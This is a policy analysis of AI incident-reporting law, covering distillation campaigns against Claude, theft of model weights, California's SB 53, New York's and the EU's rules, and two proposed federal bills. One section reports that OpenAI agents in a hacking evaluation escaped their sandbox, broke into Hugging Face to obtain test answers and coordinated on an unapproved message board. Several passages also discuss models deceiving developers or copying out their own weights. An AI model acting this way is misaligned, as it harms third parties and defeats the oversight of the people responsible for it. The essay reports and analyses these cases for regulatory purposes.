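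Each account averaged about 670 exchanges. Over two months, that would be 11 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer who uses Claude at work. The pattern appears only when someone connects the accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests, according to The Hacker News. Other campaigns were more conspicuous. Moonshot allegedly used only hundreds of accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, which would mean each made more than 3,400 exchanges on average.

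Anthropic linked the accounts through their internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Unlike ordinary use, the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding and using software tools. Identifying the company behind a campaign took more inference than linking the accounts, because the traffic passed through services that resell access.

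Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that activity across the three campaigns lasted from weeks to months (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to siphon*). He called the rivals' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't say exactly how large they were. To measure them, it would need to know which answers the rivals used in training and how their models would have performed without those answers.

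OpenAI had described similar activity in a letter to a House committee on 12 February. It wrote that Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" to get around its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Each developer could see the queries a Chinese company sent to its own models, but not the queries that company sent to other developers' models.

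In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the six companies deliberately spread their queries across providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them. The advisory appeared in September 2026, nearly two years after the earliest activity it describes, although the developers had detected and announced parts of that activity sooner.

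Anthropic's September disclosure named seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat. That is more than nine times the total for all three campaigns in February. The increase may reflect more extraction, better detection or both. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole.

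A reporting trigger based on "access" fits these campaigns badly. Anthropic knew from the first query that each account had access, because it had granted that access itself. But it still had to discover that the accounts were false and that thousands of them shared a purpose. If a law makes this kind of use reportable, it needs to specify how many connected accounts, or how much extraction, count as an incident. Otherwise a developer could have to report every false account separately, or could argue that it had nothing to report.

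### Gaps in monitoring and evidence

In May 2026 NIST, the federal standards body, held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It published their findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

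ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that ordinary security tools, which monitor networks, computers and logins, may miss events inside an AI system, such as instructions hidden in text the model reads, changes in its behaviour and unauthorised actions by AI agents. This gap matters more for unauthorised use than for weight theft, because weights are files and conventional tools can monitor file transfers, though imperfectly. An unauthorised query through a valid account may look normal in network monitoring, and only its content shows that something is wrong.

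Investigators also have trouble reproducing an incident, because a model given the same prompt again may not return the answer an intruder received. The developer therefore needs the original prompts and answers, along with records of any tools the model used. But those records can contain customers' secrets, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants identified a tension between preserving them for investigators and protecting what they contain. A developer that deletes prompts quickly to protect its customers has less evidence if it discovers a fake account months later.

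Cloud providers, resellers and other vendors can also control technical records that a developer or its customer needs. ExecutiveGov reports that participants called for contracts with audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence. The Mythos case supports including such terms. Without them, a developer might have to ask a contractor for logs that the contractor never kept or does not want to share.

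NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add advice on logging for AI systems, covering events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence. It has set no deadlines. The report collects participants' views and doesn't measure how often investigations fail, so it is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how large they are. NIST says its earlier review of how organisations monitor AI systems in use, based on three workshops in 2025 and a literature search, also found that mechanisms for sharing information about incidents were poor.

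### Who can establish each stage

The table shows who is likely to have the evidence for each of the stages described earlier, from attempted intrusion to harm. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, and a developer with unusually good or bad records would have more or less evidence than shown.

| Stage | What the developer can establish | What only outsiders may know |
|---|---|---|
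| Attempted intrusion | That someone attacked, if its defences noticed | Who was behind it, and whether other companies were targets |
| Potential access | That a login was stolen or a store left open | That the login is for sale, or that a vendor has lost it |
| Confirmed access | Which account opened the store, if the logs survive | Access through a vendor's systems; an intruder's own account of what he did |
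| Copying | How much data left, and whether a full copy was possible | That a copy exists, when the logs are missing or a permitted person made it |
| Misuse | What an account asked for on the developer's own service | Nearly all use of a stolen copy, and what a rival did with the answers |
| Harm | Rarely more than a possible link to its model | The injury or damage, and who suffered it |

Potential access is the easiest stage for a developer to confirm, because it may need only to know that a login was stolen. Each later stage is harder for it to confirm, and once the weights have been stolen, it depends almost entirely on others for evidence of what happens to them.

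The victim of an attack may see the damage without knowing which model caused it. If police or a security company find a copy of the weights, the developer can identify it by comparing the file with its own. If they find only the effects of an attack, they may need usage records to connect it to a model. After Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was breached in July 2026, OpenAI took ten days to tell it that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. OpenAI had run those models itself and had records to search, but a developer has no such records for a stolen copy.

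## What enacted AI laws require developers to report

California requires a developer to report a theft of its model weights only once the theft has injured or killed someone, which is hard for the developer to find out. New York and Illinois define a reportable theft the same way. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers must report the theft itself, but this applies only to companies that chose to sign the code.

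### California's four categories

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA, these developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of critical safety incident:

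1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm that follows when a catastrophic risk becomes real
3. a death or bodily injury that happens because someone has lost control of a frontier model
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

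A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

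Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A single minor injury meets the threshold for the weights category, because the law sets no minimum severity for bodily injury. But if a thief used a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category, however much money people lost. The loss might count under the catastrophic-risk category if it exceeded $1 billion.

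A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour duty covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose someone steals a model's weights, and the developer learns that the thief is about to use them against a hospital's computers. The theft isn't a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt, so the 24-hour duty doesn't apply even though the danger is imminent. It could apply after the first injury if more were likely to follow.

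The report is short. The developer uses the state's form to report the date, why the incident qualifies, what happened (in a "short and plain statement"), and whether it was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report when it learns more.

*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the penalty clause, which allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The clause covers only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but this clause sets no fine for them.

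Large developers could also commit themselves to reporting earlier. They must publish a framework covering, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. A company that promised in its framework to tell the state about any theft of weights would therefore have to do so. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries might reveal a problem before it hurts anyone, but they cover risk assessments rather than break-ins.

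### How the harm condition entered the bill

For much of the summer of 2025, the bill would have required developers to report confirmed unauthorised access to model weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, set out a definition that made such access reportable even if no one was harmed. At that hearing the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to widen the definition further. The table compares the August text, which included those changes, with the enacted law.

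| Subject | Bill in August 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from its materialisation | The same |
| Loss of control | Loss of control that causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
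| Deception | Deceptive techniques that subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit them | The same, but only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Dangerous capability | A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Removed |

The 24-hour duty also dates from the July hearing, when the theft of weights alone counted as an incident. Under that version, the developer who learned of a planned attack on a hospital would have had to warn the authorities within a day. The harm condition that the legislature added in September also narrowed the emergency duty, whether or not anyone intended this.

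The committee wrote in its analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Under one of the changes it listed, some kinds of critical safety incident would count only if they "actually result in harm". The analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), repeats that item. Neither analysis gives a separate reason for applying the condition to model weights.

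According to both of the committee's analyses, the reporting system should help to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The July definition fits that aim better, because a report made only after an injury comes too late to warn of that injury, though it can still prevent another.

The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter of 21 August from a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the bill's incident definition broad and vague. It gave the example of an employee who briefly gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. The bill would have made this "accidental and inconsequential event" reportable, and the association feared "over-notification" that would not promote safety. In July, a group of trade bodies led by the California Chamber of Commerce had also asked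 the legislature to "eliminate vague triggers". Amendments on 5 September, two weeks after the association's letter, added the harm condition. The timing suggests that such objections prompted it, although the committee didn't link the change to any one of them.

The harm condition excludes far more from reporting than clerical errors, which were a fair objection to the August wording. The Business Software Alliance called the employee's access inconsequential because it might not affect the model's outputs, but a spy who copies the weights doesn't change the outputs either. A legislature could have addressed the clerical error and kept theft reportable by excluding accidental access by an employee who neither copied nor altered anything. California's data-breach law has a similar exception for employees who acquire personal information in good faith for their employer's purposes.

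The Business Software Alliance also complained that the 15 days ran from "discovery", which could mean when a company "first suspects, reasonably believes, or confirms" an incident. The legislature kept the word, so the enacted law has the same ambiguity. For stolen weights, it is now also unclear how sure a developer must be that the theft caused the injury.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet welcomed the improvements in the September amendments but still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it again. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, a concern that the right to amend a report partly addresses. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Anthropic supported the bill at this stage and wrote that it would formalise practices many frontier developers already followed.

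### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of a 15-day one. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. New York's shorter deadline therefore makes little difference when weights are stolen, because no deadline can begin until the theft has hurt someone.

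The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition. It covered theft of a frontier model's weights, unauthorised access to them, and unauthorised use of the model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It didn't require anyone to have been harmed. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she had agreed with legislators on amendments that removed the broader definition and brought the act closer to California's law.

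Dropping "unauthorised use" matters as much as dropping the wording on theft. The private group that reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 apparently sent queries to the model on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Querying a model uses its weights but doesn't let the user see, change or copy them. Even California's wording of August 2025 might therefore not have covered the Mythos case or the thousands of false accounts that Chinese companies allegedly used to extract answers from Claude. New York's June wording explicitly mentioned such use, although Anthropic could still have disputed whether it increased the risk of critical harm.

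More states may adopt the same definition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, groups the California, New York and Illinois measures with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It reports that their core elements are an inspiration for a possible federal bill. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, words its definition of a critical safety incident differently.

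### What the public can learn about California's reports

The public can't request incident reports under California's public-records act. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The public must rely on disclosures by developers or officials until the office produces its first annual summary in 2027.

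That summary will cover only incidents the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If it lists no thefts of weights, there may have been none, developers may have missed them, or the thefts they noticed may not yet have injured anyone. The statute doesn't give officials the information to tell these apart.

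*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports SB 53 as a first step. The law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The report lists how to sort incident information among the choices California is making as it begins to implement the law. It also says the state will need to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". The harm condition makes this harder, because officials could learn as much from a theft stopped in time as from one that led to an injury.

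### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-known test of the four categories so far is a break-in at Hugging Face that involved no stolen weights. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful OpenAI model that it hadn't released.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Arnold and Llerena, its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

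METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they had done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, and less to get the answers.

Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, which rules out the categories on weights and on loss of control. Arnold and Llerena also rule out the category on catastrophic risk, since the damage was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. The Business Software Alliance complained in 2025 that the bill left unclear whether "harm" in this category meant harm on that scale or something smaller, and the legislature enacted the phrase unchanged. So an official could argue that an unsupervised cyberattack was a catastrophic risk beginning to materialise, and that Hugging Face's losses were harm. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by its size,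 so a court would probably agree with Arnold and Llerena.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena divide the category into three elements, and find each of them uncertain.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. But they may have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. According to Arnold and Llerena, the public didn't know in July whether the agents had tried to conceal what they were doing. METR later reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't approved, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. This category also requires that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, and METR's finding strengthens the evidence that they did. It doesn't prove deception,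 because agents can get around controls without misleading the developer. A developer could reasonably claim that exploiting a software flaw isn't a deceptive technique.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The breach happened during an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. The answer depends on how broadly one describes "this behavior". OpenAI could describe it as breaking through computer defences, which a test of cyberattack skills is meant to elicit. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since "this behavior" refers to the subversion of the developer's own controls. It also gives more sensible results, because the broad reading would exempt any escape during a hacking test, when an escape is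 most likely to do damage.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases what it could do, and an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than mass death or destruction. This is the most contestable part of their analysis. Two of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk are an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. The statute also counts intangible property, so the $1 billion threshold could include stolen data or software as well as damaged machinery. The element concerns an increase in risk, so the small losses in this incident don't determine whether it is met. An official could argue that OpenAI's agents had shown both the ability and the tendency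 to do what the legislature feared. OpenAI could reply that they had broken into one company, and that nothing showed the chance of a disaster hundreds or thousands of times larger had materially changed.

On balance, Arnold and Llerena are right that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, though they don't claim that the breach falls outside the law. When an obligation depends on several disputed elements, a reluctant company can cite doubt about any one of them as grounds for not reporting. They also object that nobody can judge deception or increased risk without the detailed information that an incident report should supply.

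Much of this difficulty came from the September 2025 amendments. Under the August wording, loss of control was reportable if it caused damage to or loss of property. The agents had escaped their sandbox and imposed costs on another company, so OpenAI would have had trouble denying that this category applied, though it might have disputed what "loss of control" means. The deception category did not yet require increased catastrophic risk either.

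OpenAI disclosed the breach despite the gap in the law, but it chose which details to publish. Arnold and Llerena list what was missing in July, including how secure the sandbox was, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long the agents had been active by then, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A California report would have answered few of these questions. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than companies that don't.

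In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors, and all 50 states require notice after leaks of certain personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a sector-specific rule.

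### Europe's act and its code

The EU regulates the same companies through a statute and a voluntary code. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is close to California's in its reliance on harm. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
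- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". According to Kodama and Chen, the act's safety requirements apply to every company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's.

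The European definition is wider than California's because it includes harm to infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, even when that harm is far from catastrophic. But it doesn't mention model theft. A regulator might argue that losing weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to the developer's property. The developer could answer that it still has its weights, and that copying a file isn't a malfunction of an AI system.

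Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights, within five days. The table gives all the Code's deadlines for an initial report.

| What happened | Time to report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
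| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code therefore requires developers to report a theft of weights sooner than a death. This makes sense if reports are meant to let an authority act, because an early warning about stolen weights may still prevent harm.

Suppose the security team in the stolen-login example discovers on day 1 that the login was stolen, proves on day 40 that the thief copied the weights, and learns on day 260 that someone has used the copy to injure people. A signatory to the Code would have to report by day 45. The report would be due by day 263 under New York's law and by day 275 under California's, unless a further imminent danger required a warning within 24 hours.

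None of these rules clearly requires a report on day 1. The Code also covers cases in which a signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the breach, but this allows for doubt only about the model's role, not about whether a breach occurred. The developer would have to decide whether a stolen login with gaps in the logs is already a "serious cybersecurity breach".

Signatories to the Code must also report much more than the short statement California requires. They must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years.

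OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other adequate means that it meets its obligations under Article 55 of the AI Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Meta would therefore be under some pressure to report a theft of weights about as quickly as the signatories, but could still argue that the act doesn't require it.

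The Code has applied to signatories since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission. The Hugging Face breach happened just before that date. If a signatory's agents break into another company, the signatory has a plain case of a serious cybersecurity breach to consider, without needing proof of deception or a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have argued that its unreleased model was exempt, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It would have had more difficulty making that argument about a model it already offered in Europe.

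### The case for waiting for harm

The narrow American wording has some advantages. A death or injury is a definite event, while "unauthorised access" can cover anything from espionage to a misconfigured account. Companies can prepare for a short list of grave incidents and avoid filing reports about small ones. The Business Software Alliance also argued that reporting deadlines take staff away from handling an ongoing incident.

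The state's capacity is limited too. The floor analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* estimated that the bill would cost the Office of Emergency Services low millions of dollars a year on a continuing basis, depending on how many staff it needs. Large numbers of trivial reports would waste some of that money. The trade groups also warned that if the office held sensitive information about AI developers, it would need strong protection against criminals and foreign governments. Their warning concerned the summaries of internal risk assessments, but it applies equally to a report that someone has a stolen copy of a model.

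These arguments apply much better to minor access errors than to completed thefts. The bank regulators had to plan for reports from thousands of institutions, whereas only a few companies have trained models above California's threshold. Even if each had several serious intrusions a year, the office could read every report. The injury test is also less clear than it looks when a stolen copy that the developer can't observe causes the injury.

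The burden argument is weaker now that the largest developers have signed the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already need staff and procedures that can report a theft of weights to Brussels within five days. Sending California a short statement as well would take them little extra work. The burden would be heavier for a frontier developer that hasn't signed the Code, particularly a small one.

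Arnold and Llerena propose that the less work a report takes, the more events should trigger it. Because the state laws require so little in a report, they argue, those laws can cover many more events, and legislatures can reserve narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. At a minimum, they would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm has occurred. If rapid reporting would interfere with the response, a company could send a simple notice and provide the details after resolving the incident. They would accept slower or periodic reports for many other events, including some like the Hugging Face breach.

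They also want regulators to have limited power to refine the definition as they learn which events matter. That would make the law easier to correct, but companies would be less certain about what they must report. California's legislature, by contrast, removed the Attorney General's proposed power to update who the bill covers. Instead, it told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year from 2027 to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

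## Bills and federal guidance that drop the harm condition

Arnold and Llerena want frontier developers to report every theft of model weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In the summer of 2026, House members introduced two bills that would require this, but Congress has passed neither. The bills differ in what a developer must believe about an intrusion before it has to report, and in how they treat failed attempts.

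### California's clause without the injury

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. Like California's SB 53, the bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Its clause on weights covers unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration, but omits California's condition that someone must die or suffer an injury. The bill also drops that condition from the clause on loss of control. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds require no harm; the exception is the clause on catastrophic risk.

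A developer would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A discussion draft from June had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The new wording avoids the ambiguity that the Business Software Alliance found in California's word "discovery", because it requires only a reasonable belief.

This standard depends on the facts a developer has, not on what it concludes from them. Suppose a security team sees two terabytes sent from the weight store to an unfamiliar address at night, and the access log shows that an engineer's account read the complete weights just before. Most people would believe that someone had copied the model. The 72-hour period would start even if managers wanted another month to investigate. A bank's 36-hour period, by contrast, starts only when the bank itself determines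 that an incident has occurred.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't contain a potential-access trigger, because it still requires a reasonable belief that access has happened. A stolen login shows only that access could have happened, so much would depend on the surrounding facts. If the thief had used every other password he stole that morning within minutes of stealing it, the developer could reasonably believe that he had used this one too. If a phishing page had captured the password and nothing suggested that anyone had tried it, access would be possible, but a belief that it had happened would be hard to call reasonable. Gaps in the logs aren't enough on their own to support that belief, because the bill contains no presumption of access.

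If the team learns nothing more until it proves on day 40 that the thief opened the store, the report is due by day 43. If it finds a suspicious transfer on day 12, the report is probably due by day 15. The three days begin only when the developer actually learns the facts, so a developer could argue that an alarm nobody had read did not start them. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts, whereas the FTC's Safeguards Rule counts the knowledge of any employee other than the person who committed the breach.

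Like California's law, the bill requires developers to warn the police of imminent danger within 24 hours. Dropping the injury condition also restores the purpose of this duty, because a theft of model weights is an incident even if no one has been hurt. A developer that learns the thief plans to attack a hospital would therefore have to warn the police before the attack.

The clerical error that worried the Business Software Alliance would become reportable again. An employee who briefly gets into the weight store by mistake has had unauthorised access, and the bill has no exception for accidents. The report would only need to give the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, though the official who receives it could require more by regulation.

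That official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too, and they or the federal Attorney General could sue a developer for up to $1 million a day for each violation. This fine would apply to anyone who has begun training a model above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas California's applies only to large developers. The reporting section does not limit the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it, which gives developers a reason to interpret "reasonable belief" narrowly.

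### Attempts, evidence and luck

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a wider reporting trigger in June. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary could base the choice on a model's capabilities instead of the computing used to train it. Those developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The Secretary could shorten that period, and would have to require faster reports when serious harm was imminent or under way.

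The clause on weights covers three kinds of activity:

- unauthorised access to weights, theft of them, or an attempted theft that the developer reasonably assesses had "a credible prospect" of success
- evidence that weights "have been exfiltrated or materially compromised"
- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying by itself to copy its weights out, or is helping someone to transfer them without authority outside a testing environment

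The reference to evidence in Moran's bill lowers the standard of proof more than it may appear to. Suppose a stranger on a criminal forum offers to sell a developer's newest model and posts a small sample of what he claims are its weights. The developer thinks he is probably bluffing but can't explain the sample. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could say that it doesn't yet reasonably believe anyone took the weights. Under Moran's bill, the sample is itself evidence of exfiltration, and the developer would struggle to deny having seen it.

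The wording on attempts excludes the routine probing that every large company constantly faces. A rule that covered each failed sign-in would produce too many reports for anyone to read. An attacker who stole an administrator's login and reached the last barrier before the weights had a credible prospect of success, unlike someone who guessed at passwords from outside. The developer makes this assessment itself, but it has to be reasonable, so an official could challenge it later.

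The drafting leaves unclear whether the phrase about a credible prospect applies only to attempts or also to unauthorised access. If it applies to both, it would excuse the employee who opened the store by mistake and had no way to take anything. Congress could state explicitly that it covers both.

A separate clause covers near misses. It applies when one of the listed incidents or harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by something other than the developer's own safeguards. The bill's examples are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent, and "other fortuity". The table applies the clause to variations on the stolen login, assuming that theft was likely and that the model was dangerous enough to pose such a risk. The table's answers are interpretations, since no court or agency has applied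 the wording.

| Why the thief didn't take the weights | Near miss under the bill? |
|---|---|
| He didn't realise what the login opened | Probably, because only luck prevented the theft |
| Police arrested him over another crime before he signed in | Probably, because a third party prevented it |
| The store required a second employee's approval and refused him | No, because a safeguard worked, though he may have made a reportable attempt |
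| The security team cancelled the login before he tried it | Probably not, because the developer's response prevented it |

This threshold is unusual. It spares a developer from reporting attacks that its defences stopped, and concentrates reports on those against which it had no effective defence. An authority would lose some information, since a safeguard that stopped a skilled thief is worth describing to other companies. But the reports it received would concern weaknesses that a second thief could exploit.

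In the original example, the stolen login worked for an hour and nobody can tell whether the thief used it. If he opened the store, the event was unauthorised access. If only luck kept him from opening it, the event may have been a near miss. A developer might therefore reasonably believe that one of these reportable events had occurred without knowing which. If this argument succeeded, a report on a login stolen on day 1 would be due by day 8. The developer could reply that its team cancelled the login within the hour, so luck was not the only thing that prevented a theft. The bill does not contain a potential-access trigger, but it comes much closer to one than the FRONTIER Act does.

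Moran's bill also gives developers more protection when they report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or penalise that developer. Officials could still act on the report to reduce a danger, enforce the reporting duty, or pursue the developer with evidence they obtained independently. This protection is broader than that in the federal contract clause, which says that reporting a breach isn't by itself proof of poor safeguards. The bill's penalty for failing to report, up to $2 million a day, is also larger than the FRONTIER Act's.

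### Stolen parts and borrowed models

The bills define model weights differently. In the FRONTIER Act, as in California's law, a weight is a single numerical parameter, so a thief who copies a tenth of the file has taken model weights. Moran's definition covers parameters or other internal artifacts "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use" of the model, so it would include a compressed copy that works nearly as well as the original. A tenth of the file probably isn't enough to run anything, so under this definition its loss might be reportable only as an attempt. A spy who sends the weights out slowly over months might not complete a "theft" until near the end.

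Neither bill mentions unauthorised use of a model that stays on the developer's machines. The FRONTIER Act's weights clause doesn't cover the private group that queried Claude Mythos Preview, since the group apparently never accessed the weights. An official might call such use "loss of control" of the model, a phrase missing from the bill's list of definitions. But the deleted California wording and the surrounding clauses concern a model that escapes its developer's control, and a developer could reasonably argue that unauthorised use is a different problem.

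Moran's near-miss clause might apply, somewhat by accident. One of the bill's categories is a capability that could materially help offensive cyber operations, and one of its examples of luck is a user's lack of intent. The Mythos group reportedly gained unauthorised access to a model good at hacking but used it for something else, which resembles that example. But the developer would still have to consider harm "reasonably likely", and access by a handful of hobbyists might not meet that test. The Secretary could avoid this question by adding a new category through regulation, as the bill allows, and unauthorised use of a restricted model would be an obvious choice.

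| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates |
| How sure must the developer be? | It has facts that establish a reasonable belief | It knows or reasonably believes, and evidence of exfiltration is enough |
| Is a completed theft of weights reportable? | Yes | Yes |
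| Is a failed theft reportable? | Only if the thief gained access | Yes, if it had a credible prospect of success |
| Is a stolen login with no sign of use reportable? | Probably not | Arguably |
| Is unauthorised use of a hosted model reportable? | Probably not | Not directly, though the near-miss clause might reach it |
| How long does the developer have? | 72 hours | Seven days at most |

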